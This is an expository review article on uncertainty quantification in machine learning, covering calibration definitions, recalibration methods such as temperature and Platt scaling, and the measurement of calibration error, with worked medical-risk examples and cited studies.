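# Criteria for Reliable Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning: Calibration, Validity under Distribution Shift and Interpretability

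## What is an uncertainty estimate, and what could make it trustworthy?

An uncertainty estimate is any quantity that a machine-learning system reports to show how unsure its output is. Machine-learning systems are programs that people fit to example data instead of writing the rules by hand. They are often right and sometimes badly wrong, and a user looking at a single output usually can't tell which. An uncertainty estimate, such as a percentage next to a diagnosis or a range around a temperature forecast, should help the user judge. Uncertainty quantification, the field concerned with producing these estimates, has many methods but much less agreement about what they are for. Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues (2022) observe in *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* that uncertainty has no agreed formal definition and that researchers who propose new methods test them in inconsistent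 ways.

Uncertainty estimates also matter to AI safety researchers. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists among its open problems how to build systems that "explicitly track and communicate their uncertainty", partly so that people could query what a system treats as likely, and not just what a human would say.

### Forms and uses

The most familiar form of uncertainty estimate is a probability. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a program that reads a scan of the retina and reports the chance that the eye is diseased. A doctor can use this number to decide what to do, and would probably order different tests at 0.1% and at 30%, even though the eye is more likely healthy than diseased in both cases.

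When the output is a quantity, the system can report an interval. A forecast that the day's high will fall between 82°F and 88°F carries more doubt than a forecast of 83°F to 85°F, and someone planning around the weather can prepare for the whole range. A prediction set does the same job for categories. Given a smudged digit on an envelope, a zip-code reader might return "1 or 7"; the post office can sort envelopes with a single candidate automatically and pass the others to a clerk. (Conformal prediction, a procedure that turns any model's scores into such sets, comes with a guarantee about how often they contain the true answer.)

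An ignorance score only has to rise where the training data gave the model little information, and it need not correspond to any frequency. A common way to compute one is to train several models on the same task, called an "ensemble", and measure how much their answers differ. The models tend to agree on inputs like those in the training data and may disagree elsewhere, though Rudner and Toner point out that they can also all give the same wrong answer, which looks like confidence. People use these scores to flag unusual inputs and to decide which data to gather next. In active learning, for instance, a developer pays experts to label the examples with the highest scores and then retrains the model on them.

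The last type is stated confidence, as when a chatbot writes "I'm about 90% sure" or "this is probably right". The statement is part of the generated text, and one has to test whether it can be treated as a probability. Users mainly rely on it to decide whether to check an answer elsewhere.

Any of these forms can also support abstaining (the system gives no answer) or deferring (a person decides instead). *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of what a customer might ask for. A hospital might want a program to outline structures in a CT scan only if the program is at least 99.5% certain. A factory might want an inspection program to handle as many products as it can and leave the doubtful ones to human inspectors, as long as fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the plant defective.

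Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues proposed deferral for mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). The program decides the cases where its certainty is high and refers the rest to a radiologist. Verboom and colleagues later tried a similar scheme on about 41,000 Dutch screening exams from 2003 to 2018. It cut the radiologists' workload by 38% with comparable rates of recall and cancer detection, according to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025). Because the scans were old, the results did not affect anyone's care. In a release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, one of the researchers said "we're not there yet" about sending women home without any radiologist seeing their scans.

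### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains given the available inputs. For example, two patients can have identical medical records, yet only one falls ill, and more records of the same kind would not help a model tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to learn from. If the training data held only a handful of patients over 90, the model's risk estimate for a 93-year-old may be far off, and more records of patients that age would fix that. The distinction came from risk analysis and reliability engineering and entered machine learning around 2014 (Paplhám, Waegeman et al., *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026).

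The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters most to someone deciding whether to collect more data, since more data of the same kind reduces only the epistemic part. But Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the type of model and which features of each case it receives. For example, adding a new blood test to the model's inputs may explain some of the seemingly irreducible difference in outcome between two patients who had looked identical to the model.

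### A running example, and two ways to score it

Suppose a model estimates the risk of a disease for 1,000 patients. Half belong to group A, where the true risk is 10%, and half to group B, where it is 50%. So about 50 people in A and 250 in B have the disease, or 30% of all patients. "True risk" means the frequency of the disease among patients with the same inputs to the model. Nobody knows these figures in a real hospital, but the example fixes them so that we can compare a model's estimates with the truth.

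Discrimination is a model's ability to separate the ill from the healthy. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. For a model that reports exactly 10% for everyone in A and 50% for everyone in B, the ill patient scores higher when they come from B and the healthy one comes from A, which has probability 250/300 × 450/700, about 0.54. Both come from the same group, and so tie, with probability about 0.40. The AUROC is therefore 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Every risk the model reports is correct, but its AUROC is well below 1 because half of group B is ill and nothing in the inputs distinguishes that half from the rest. Researchers also use AUROC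 to measure how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The Brier score also depends on their size: it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If a forecaster says 80% and the true chance is 80%, the expected score is

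0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16.

Had the forecaster rounded up to 100%, the expected score would be 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse, and no stated number does better than 0.16. A score with this property, that reporting the true probability gives the best expected result, is a proper scoring rule. It is "strictly" proper, as the Brier score is, if no other report does equally well. (With more than two possible outcomes, one adds up the squared differences over all of them. Applied to a yes-or-no event, that version gives exactly double the figures above.)

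Of the 0.20, 0.16 would remain even for a perfect forecaster, and the other 0.04 is the penalty for saying 100% instead of 80%. Every proper scoring rule allows this split, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses it to tie the part that remains to aleatoric uncertainty and the excess to epistemic uncertainty. Computing either part for a real patient requires the true probability, but a hospital observes only whether the patient had the disease.

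### The three criteria and where they come from

The first proposed criterion is calibration, which means that of the predictions to which the system assigns an 80% probability, 80% turn out true. The second is validity under distribution shift, which means that the estimates stay accurate when the system is used on data that differ from those used to fit or calibrate it, as when a self-driving car trained in San Francisco has to drive in snow in Boston. The third is interpretability, which means that the people who rely on an estimate can understand what it means and what it is based on.

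Rudner and Toner's brief centres on calibration and validity under distribution shift, and CSET's one-page companion, *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"*, gives each a sentence. The brief gives interpretability less prominence, discussing it under practical considerations alongside interface design and user training, though it calls interpretability extremely important where safety is critical. Other papers link interpretability more closely to calibration. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) makes the benefit to users conditional on estimates being "well-calibrated and effectively communicated". *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) goes further and treats calibration as a notion aimed at human interpretation from the start. If that is right, the criteria of calibration and interpretability overlap.

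Other published lists divide the criteria differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite imagery, lists three requirements: calibration, robustness to shift, and the ability to identify individual inputs about which a model lacks knowledge. It also audits 152 papers presenting such models, none of which reported a calibration measure. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a specification from the German standards body, has separate requirement headings for calibration, overconfidence and the interpretability of results. An international specification is also in preparation. Its proposers, in BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, cite a need for "objectively verifiable criteria". Trivedi and Nord, two researchers in scientific machine learning, propose three axes of their own, which they call "necessary (if not sufficient)".

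Sicking and colleagues at Fraunhofer and Volkswagen sort the possible requirements into ten categories. Two cover calibration, one across the whole dataset and one for individual inputs. They want both to extend to unfamiliar data, so the categories also address distribution shift. Much of the rest concerns engineering, including low computing requirements, little loss of accuracy and technical simplicity. Another category is the ability to solve the task the estimate is meant for.

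Bouvier and colleagues make that last item the whole list. They ask whether an estimate helps with five jobs:

- handing the hardest cases to an expert;
- detecting the model's errors;
- spotting inputs from an unfamiliar source;
- noticing that a whole batch of data has shifted;
- predicting how far accuracy will drop on shifted data.

Calibration is not on the list at all, except as one of the methods they put to the test.

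### Necessary or sufficient for what?

As is typical in the literature, *Density-Regression* (2024), a paper on a method for predicting quantities, calls calibration "only a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimation", since a calibrated model can still give intervals too wide to be of much use. The point about wide intervals is fair, but whether calibration is necessary depends on what "good" means.

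Whether a criterion is necessary or sufficient depends on the purpose of the estimate. A criterion is necessary for a purpose if no estimate that fails it can serve that purpose, and sufficient if every estimate that meets it serves that purpose. A criterion can be both or neither, and one that is neither may still help.

Go back to the 1,000 patients, and suppose the model reports 1% for group A and 5% for group B. These figures are a tenth of the true risks, so the model is badly miscalibrated. A clinic with 500 appointments to give out, which simply invites the patients with the highest scores, will invite exactly group B. It could not do better with the true risks. A doctor who treats everyone above 20% will treat nobody, and will miss all 250 ill patients in group B. The same failure of calibration is harmless for the clinic and disastrous for the doctor. (Whether the doctor needs full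 calibration, or only figures on the right side of 20%, is a further question.)

For some purposes, a biased uncertainty estimate can even be preferable. Sicking and colleagues contrast a component that only logs uncertainty, for engineers to study later, with one that can trigger an action such as a safe stop. The logged estimates should be right on average. For the trigger, they suggest that a slight overestimate of uncertainty might be welcome as a safety margin, and that accuracy in the individual critical situation matters much more than average accuracy. They also insist that each measurable requirement specify the kind of input it covers, a measure of quality and a pass mark. Uses differ most in the pass mark they require. A gambler can profit from winning 50.1% of even bets, whereas a system that works in 99.9% of situations may still need a fallback for the other 0.1%.

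Measurements also show that the best uncertainty estimate for one purpose may not be the best for another. Bouvier and colleagues tested several kinds of estimate on seven tabular datasets, with yes-or-no predictions about such things as income and credit default. For one model, an ensemble of ten neural networks, they computed both total and epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty was better at detecting the model's own errors, with an AUROC of 0.798 against 0.748 for epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty was better at detecting inputs from an unfamiliar source, with 0.579 against a near-chance 0.506. A crude alternative that ignores the model, the average distance to the ten nearest training examples with the same label, reached 0.639 on that task. For error detection, the ensemble's top predicted probability did as well as any more elaborate estimate. The unfamiliar inputs were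 only mildly different from the training data, though. In the income data, the models were trained on men and women were the unfamiliar group, so the low scores may not indicate how well these estimates detect stranger inputs.

Later work on images supports this. In the benchmark in *probly* (2026), a paper presenting a software library, a single ordinary model was again highly competitive at abstaining on doubtful cases. Hofman and colleagues compared measures built from different scoring rules and found that the best one for abstaining matched how the task penalised errors, while other measures were better for spotting unfamiliar inputs and for choosing which data to label. Paplhám and colleagues argue that better estimation would not remove the disagreement, because even the ideal score differs from one task to another. They advise researchers to state which decision an estimate of epistemic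 uncertainty should support before anyone judges how good it is.

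## What does it mean for a model's probabilities to be calibrated?

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a disease. Write X for the inputs about the patient, f(X) for the probability the model reports, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The model is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The left side is the average outcome among all patients who received the same predicted risk. The equation means that 20% of the patients given a 20% risk are ill, and likewise for every other risk the model outputs.

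Calibration requires more than a correct average prediction. Suppose a model mixes up the two groups of 500 patients in the running example, and reports 50% for group A (true risk 10%) and 10% for group B (true risk 50%). Its average prediction is 30%, which matches the share of patients who are ill, but only 10% of those given a 50% risk are ill. A miscalibrated model can overestimate some probabilities and underestimate others. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reports 60% where the true frequency is 50%, and 90% where it is 99%.

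A calibrated model can still be useless for distinguishing patients who are ill from those who are not. If 300 of 1,000 patients are ill, a model that reports 30% for every patient is calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing, and its Brier score is 0.21, worse than the 0.17 of a model that reports the true risks.

### More than two possible answers

When there are several possible answers (or "classes"), the model reports a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Write f_k(X) for the probability of answer k. There are now three common definitions:

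- **Top answer:** P(Y = ŷ | p̂) = p̂, where ŷ is the answer with the highest probability and p̂ is that probability. When the model is 80% confident in its top answer, that answer is right 80% of the time.
- **Class by class:** P(Y = k | f_k(X)) = f_k(X) for every answer k. If we treat each answer as a separate yes-or-no question, the model is calibrated on all of them.
- **Whole distribution:** P(Y = k | f(X)) = f_k(X) for every answer k. Among the cases that received exactly the same list, the answers occur in exactly the listed proportions.

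A model can be calibrated for its top answer but not class by class. Suppose it always reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for three diagnoses whose true frequencies are (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Its top answer is right half the time, which matches the reported probability, but the third diagnosis occurs 30% of the time and the model reports 20%. This error matters a lot if the third diagnosis is the dangerous one. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) makes the same point about safety-critical uses, where the right action can depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. As a partial remedy, Thompson and Desai (2026), in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, also compare the second-highest probability with how often the second choice is right, and so on down the list. This would expose the problem here, because the second choice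 has a reported probability of 30% but is right 20% of the time.

It is tempting to read the three definitions as a ladder, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) does rank them that way, with top-answer calibration the weakest. The top rung is correct: calibration of the whole distribution implies the other two. But Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, show that class-by-class calibration does not imply top-answer calibration. A small example is enough. Suppose a model gives each of these three forecasts equally often:

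| Reported probabilities | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.0) |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |

The model gives the first answer a probability of 40% in two of the rows, and the answer's true frequency in those rows averages (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4. The probabilities in the other columns also match the average true frequencies, so the model is calibrated class by class. But in the top row, the only one where the model's highest probability is 40%, its top answer is right only 30% of the time.

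Top-answer calibration also doesn't ensure that a model names the most common answer. Resin and colleagues give the example of a forecast of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) where the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The stated 40% is accurate, but the second answer is more common than the one the model names. They suggest checking separately whether each answer is the most frequent one in the cases where the model names it. They also rightly criticize the terminology. "Top-label calibration", for instance, can mean the top-answer definition above or a stricter one that must hold separately for each answer the model names.

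The main reason not to require calibration of the whole distribution is that it is hard to check. An image classifier with 1,000 classes will almost never report the same list of probabilities twice, so there is no set of identical forecasts in which to count outcomes. This difficulty disappears for yes-or-no questions because a single number fixes the whole list, and the whole-distribution and class-by-class definitions both reduce to the formula at the start of this section. Top-answer calibration is weaker even for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it reports "ill, 80%" and 70% of the time when it reports "healthy, 80%". If it gives the two reports equally often, it is right 80% of the time at 80% confidence, so it meets the top-answer definition at that confidence level even though each report is off by 10 percentage points.

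### Groups and single cases

All the definitions so far are averages over cases with the same forecast, and those cases may have little else in common. The constant 30% forecast is calibrated overall, but it is three times too high for everyone in group A and much too low for everyone in group B. Multicalibration rules this out. Given a collection of groups that someone has specified in advance, it requires

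E[Y | f(X), X in G] = f(X) for every group G in the collection.

That is, of the members of G given a 20% risk, 20% are ill, whichever of the groups G is. The groups may overlap, so one patient can count as a woman, as someone over 70 and as a diabetic. The idea goes back to work on fairness by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018. (Multicalibration also gives some protection when the mix of groups changes, a matter for a later section.)

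How demanding it is to require calibration within groups depends entirely on which groups are included. Suppose a model reports a 10% risk for everyone in group A and 50% for everyone in group B, and these match the actual rates. The model is calibrated within both groups. But if smokers in A have a risk of 18% and non-smokers 2%, the model fails once smokers are included as a group. If every possible group were included, a model would pass only by reporting the true risk given all the inputs, and no finite dataset could confirm that it did. Practical versions therefore allow a small error and leave out groups too small to check.

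None of these definitions guarantees that a probability is right for an individual patient, which is what a doctor would ideally want. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that a model calibrated over the whole distribution can still be far from the true probabilities for a particular input.

The *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026) from QUMPHY, a European measurement-science project, defines terms for these scales. "Global" reliability is reliability over the whole test set, and "individual" reliability concerns a single prediction. "Local" reliability concerns cases with a similar stated uncertainty, which are not necessarily similar patients. "Adaptivity" is reliability over subsets chosen in some other way, such as recordings with a poor signal. The project argues that clinical use needs individual reliability,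 but concedes that there is no robust way to measure it.

QUMPHY's researchers tested eight techniques on recordings of the pulse made with optical sensors. One task was to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. For one version of the network used in this task, recalibration reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, from 0.071 to 0.048. But when the researchers split the recordings by whether atrial fibrillation was present, recalibration appeared to do harm. ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.229 for recordings without atrial fibrillation and from 0.222 to 0.338 for recordings with it.

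The report is wrong to treat this as evidence of poor reliability within each class, because the split uses the outcome itself. Even a perfect model would show a large "error" on such a split. If a model reports the true risks of 10% and 50% for our 1,000 patients, its average stated risk among the 300 who are ill is about 43%, while 100% of them are ill. A fair test of calibration within groups needs groups that we can identify before knowing the outcome. The test recordings also came from only 24 people, five of them without the condition.

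### Predictions of quantities

For a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, a model can report quantiles. Its 90% quantile, for example, is a value that it gives a 90% chance of not being exceeded. Write q_α(X) for the quantile at level α. For a continuous quantity, the basic requirement is

P(Y ≤ q_α(X)) = α for every α between 0 and 1.

If a model's temperature forecasts are calibrated, the temperature should be at or below the stated 90% quantile on 90% of days, at or below the stated median on half of them, and so on. The range from the 5% to the 95% quantile should then contain the actual temperature on 90% of days.

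An average can hide offsetting errors. If the temperature exceeds the predicted 90% quantile on 2% of summer days and 18% of winter days, the yearly figure is still the required 10%. The stronger version of quantile calibration, P(Y ≤ q_α(X) | q_α(X)) = α, requires the temperature to be at or below the quantile with frequency α among days with the same predicted quantile. This forecaster would fail that test because the summer quantiles are higher than the winter ones, so grouping days by quantile separates the seasons. Calibration of the whole predicted distribution is an even stronger condition, which Resin and colleagues consider very difficult, if not impossible, to check for numerical quantities.

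### Recalibrating a model

Developers usually correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. They learn a correction to its outputs from labelled data held out from training, called the calibration set. Three corrections are standard.

**Temperature scaling** divides a neural network's raw scores for the possible answers by one adjustable number, the temperature T, before the network converts them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, this means dividing the log-odds by T. With T = 2, a stated 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. A T above 1 makes the model less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. The ranking of the answers for a given case never changes, so accuracy stays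 the same.

**Platt scaling** also adds a shift, so the new log-odds are a × (old log-odds) + b, and the developer fits both a and b to the calibration set. Temperature scaling can't correct the earlier model that reported 1% for group A and 5% for group B, a tenth of the true risks, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number can never raise 5% to 50%. Platt scaling with a ≈ 1.33 and b ≈ 3.92 gives the correct 10% and 50%.

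**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the calibration cases by score, averages neighbouring outcomes wherever the higher-scored one is lower, and repeats until the values never decrease. If the sorted outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third are out of order and both become 0.5, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The result is a step function that can take almost any rising shape. With little data, though, some of the steps will reflect chance, and cases on the same step get the same probability.

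Berta and colleagues compared corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a model with a tabular or image dataset. They ranked methods by how much the Brier score improved. Ranking by calibration error alone would favor a method that gives everyone the average risk. A correction that uses only the model's output can't make the model better at separating cases, so any improvement in the expected Brier score has to come from better calibration.

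Platt scaling applied to the log-odds was among the three best methods on average for binary tasks. Ordinary isotonic regression did worse than a smoothed variant, and binning methods often lowered the measured ECE while making the predictions worse overall. No method consistently improved classical models on tabular data, but the gains for image models were clear. The best method for tasks with several classes was a heavily constrained correction with many parameters. Loosely constrained corrections with as many parameters hardly improved on temperature scaling.

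How well a correction works also depends on how closely the calibration set resembles later cases. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that recalibration improves calibration on familiar data but doesn't show where the model lacks knowledge. For the blood-pressure task in the QUMPHY report, researchers scored how well the stated uncertainty matched the actual size of the errors, with 0 being perfect. Temperature scaling improved one network's score for systolic pressure from 0.116 to 0.025 when the same patients appeared in the training, calibration and test data, but worsened it from 0.059 to 0.094 when the test patients were new. The researchers suspect that the 45 calibration patients were too unlike the 144 test patients, though they don't rule out a fault in their implementation.

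### When experts disagree about the answer

Every formula above uses an outcome Y, but some inputs have no agreed outcome. For example, people may disagree about whether a blurry photo shows a cat or a dog. Datasets usually record the majority label and discard the rest. If 70% of people say "cat" for each photo like this one, the recorded label is always "cat". A model calibrated to the majority label should then assign "cat" a probability near 100%, while one calibrated to the spread of labels should assign it 70%.

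Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, compared calibration against majority labels with calibration against the actual label distribution. They first used artificial data in which one of three clusters was ambiguous, with labels split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced the calibration error on the usual test, which compares predictions with those same labels, from 3.25% to 1.11%. However, the error rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the actual split.

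They then fitted the temperature in two ways on four datasets with several labels per case, once to the majority label and once to the spread of labels. The table shows the ECE that remained, measured against randomly drawn individual labels, for one of the two models tested on each dataset.

| Dataset | Labels per case | Fitted to majority | Fitted to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photos) | about 51, human | 4.3% | 1.5% |
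| ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 100, human | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 9, simulated | 18.7% | 9.8% |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 5, simulated | 22.3% | 5.1% |

A correction fitted to the spread of labels should be expected to do better when tested against that spread, but the size of the gap is informative, as is the failure of more flexible corrections to close it. On CIFAR-10H, a method with a full matrix of parameters, fitted to majority labels, left an error of 4.5%, slightly worse than plain temperature scaling. Fitting to one label per photo from a randomly chosen person worked as well as fitting to all 51, because random labels have the right frequencies across many photos even though each is a single opinion. The figures for skin lesions deserve less weight because Tao and colleagues simulated the dermatologists, with a chance of disagreement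 that depended on the type of lesion and not on the individual image.

Treating a randomly drawn opinion as the "true label" suits a question like whether one sentence follows from another, where there may be no answer beyond what readers think. It suits melanoma less well, because a biopsy can often settle whether a lesion is cancerous. If 30% of dermatologists suspect cancer, it doesn't follow that 30% of such lesions are cancerous. A patient presumably wants a probability calibrated to the biopsy result rather than to the majority label or the spread of opinions. A claim that a model is calibrated should therefore specify the outcome it is calibrated to.

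### Are current models overconfident?

Much of the interest in recalibration dates from 2017, when Guo and colleagues reported that the neural networks of the time were systematically overconfident and proposed temperature scaling to correct this. Systematic overconfidence is no longer a general fact about neural networks, though it is still often repeated as one.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared older image classifiers with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling easily corrected the problem, lowering the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021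 for the Vision Transformer. The pattern held less consistently on medical images, where calibration depended more on the type of network than on its generation.

Other recent work still finds overconfidence. The heart-rhythm networks in the QUMPHY study were overconfident before recalibration. Both photo classifiers that Tao and colleagues adapted to CIFAR-10H were also overconfident, since they needed a temperature of about 2 even when judged against majority labels. These classifiers were older designs fine-tuned on a small dataset, so they don't contradict the ImageNet result. But the direction of the error evidently depends on the model, its training and the task, so a developer has to measure it each time.

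## How is calibration measured, and how far can the measurement be trusted?

The usual way to check calibration is to group test cases with similar predictions and compare the average prediction in each group with how often the event happened. Suppose a model has estimated the risk of a disease for 1,000 patients, and we sort them into five bins by stated risk:

| Stated risk | Patients | Average stated risk | Share who are ill | Gap | Gap × share of patients |
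|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 400 | 10% | 8% | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 20–40% | 250 | 30% | 24% | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 40–60% | 150 | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 60–80% | 120 | 70% | 55% | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| 80–100% | 80 | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.016 |

A reliability diagram plots the third column on the horizontal axis against the fourth on the vertical axis. If the model were calibrated, the points would lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Here all five lie below it, so the model overstates the risk, most of all for patients with the highest stated risks.

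Adding up the last column gives 0.072, the binned estimate of the expected calibration error (ECE). On average, the stated risk is about 7 percentage points off. The estimate is the sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |ȳ_b − p̄_b|, where n_b of the n cases fall in bin b, ȳ_b is the share of them in which the event happened, and p̄_b is their average prediction. When there are several possible answers, researchers usually apply the formula to the top answer, comparing its stated probability with how often it is right.

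Some researchers report the largest gap instead, which is 0.20 here. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* suggests this "maximum calibration error" for risk-averse uses, because an average can hide a large error that affects few cases. But the gaps are also noisiest in the bins with the fewest cases.

### Why the answer depends on the bins

The quantity that the bins are meant to estimate is

ECE = E| E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |,

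which compares each exact prediction with the frequency of the event among cases that received it. Bins pool different predictions, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) names the two errors that result: opposite gaps inside a bin can cancel, and the averages in each bin are subject to chance.

Binning can make a model look better calibrated than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose half the patients in the lowest bin have a stated risk of 5% and the other half 15%, while the true risk is 10% for all of them. Every prediction is off by 5 percentage points, but the average prediction matches the average outcome, so the bin adds nothing to the estimated error. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the apparent error but not raise it. A miscalibrated model can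 have a binned ECE of exactly zero.

Chance, by contrast, raises the measured ECE. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so random gaps above and below zero add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated model has a true ECE of zero, but if its predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it is tested on 1,000 cases, its expected binned ECE is about 0.03 with ten bins and about 0.1 with a hundred. If every case has its own bin, the expected value is a third, because each prediction is then compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. With 100,000 cases and ten bins, it would fall to about 0.003.

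Which effect dominates depends on the model, the number of bins and the amount of data. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *V-ECE* that the binned estimate tends to be too high. An ECE of 0.03 on a small test set may therefore be no evidence of miscalibration, and two ECEs are hard to compare unless the test sets and bins are similar.

The choice of bins also matters for real systems. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the confidence that OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 stated for its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between ten and twenty bins. Most of the stated confidences were 90, 95 or 100, so moving one bin boundary could reassign a large share of the answers. As a partial remedy, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) keeps adding bins as long as accuracy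 rises from each bin to the next. This avoids an arbitrary choice of the number of bins, but it assumes that accuracy rises with confidence.

No estimator can measure calibration error accurately in every case from a finite sample. Suppose a model's predicted risks of illness vary continuously between 49% and 51%, so that no two people get exactly the same number. If every outcome is a fair coin toss, the model is almost perfectly calibrated. But the outcomes could instead follow a highly irregular rule that ties each number to a certain outcome, with half the numbers assigned to illness and half to health. Everyone with a predicted risk of 0.50013 might be ill, for example, and everyone with 0.50014 healthy. Every prediction would then be off by about 50 percentage points. A finite sample contains each number at most once, so the data look the same in both cases, and any estimator must be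 badly wrong in at least one of them.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state the general result for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. If a model's predictions cover some interval around c, then for any estimator there are cases in which its expected value is off by at least c(1 − c)/2 (or arbitrarily close to that), however large the sample. For c = 0.5 that is 0.125, half the difference between the squared errors in the two worlds above, which are about 0 and 0.25.

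The second world is absurd, and estimation becomes feasible once we assume that miscalibration does not vary so erratically. Chatterjee and Barber's estimator, rankECE, needs no bins. It sorts the test cases by predicted probability, multiplies each case's error (outcome minus prediction) by the error of the next case in the list, and averages the products. If the model is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average zero. If it overstates the risk by 10 percentage points in some range, the errors there average −0.1 and the products of neighbouring errors average 0.01, the square of the gap. The estimator's expected value never exceeds the true squared ECE, and for reasonably smooth miscalibration the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

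Berta and colleagues instead fit a recalibration to part of the test data and measure how much it improves the predictions on the rest, using a score chosen so that the best possible improvement equals the ECE. No recalibration can exceed that improvement, so the result is, in expectation, a lower bound on the true calibration error. In tests where the true error was known, the method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for yes-or-no questions and the most accurate of five for questions with several possible answers. A high value from either method is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a low value is weaker evidence of calibration because the recalibration may have failed to capture the miscalibration.

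### Three demands on a measure

ECE is only one way to define the distance from perfect calibration, and much recent theory is about what a better definition should achieve. Researchers make three main demands:

- **Testable:** we can estimate the measure reliably from a finite sample, without assumptions about the data.
- **Actionable:** a small value guarantees that people who act on the predictions as if they were true probabilities make nearly the best decisions that those predictions allow.
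- **Truthful:** a forecaster gets the best expected score on a sample by reporting the true probabilities.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, set out the conflict between the first two. ECE is actionable, but it is testable only for models that output a limited number of distinct values. A newer alternative, the distance from calibration, has the opposite problem:

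dCE = the smallest possible E|g(X) − f(X)|, over all perfectly calibrated models g.

In words, it is the least by which one would have to move the predictions, on average, to make them calibrated. Rossellini and colleagues propose a third measure, cutoff calibration error:

Cutoff = the largest possible | E[(Y − f(X)) × 1{f(X) in I}] |, over all intervals I.

The term 1{f(X) in I} equals 1 if the prediction falls in the interval I and 0 otherwise. To calculate the cutoff error, one adds up outcome minus prediction over the cases in an interval, divides by the total number of cases, and finds the interval where the result is furthest from zero. In the table at the start of this section, the model overstates the risk in every bin, so the worst interval is the whole scale and the cutoff error is 0.072, the same as the binned ECE. If the model had overstated low risks, contributing 0.04, and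 understated high risks, contributing 0.03, the ECE would be 0.07 and the cutoff error 0.04.

The measures are related by

dCE² / 9 ≤ Cutoff ≤ ECE, and dCE ≤ ECE.

A small ECE thus ensures that the other two are small, and a small cutoff error ensures a small distance from calibration, although the square makes this bound loose. But the distance from calibration can be close to zero while the cutoff error is large, and the cutoff error can be close to zero while the ECE is large.

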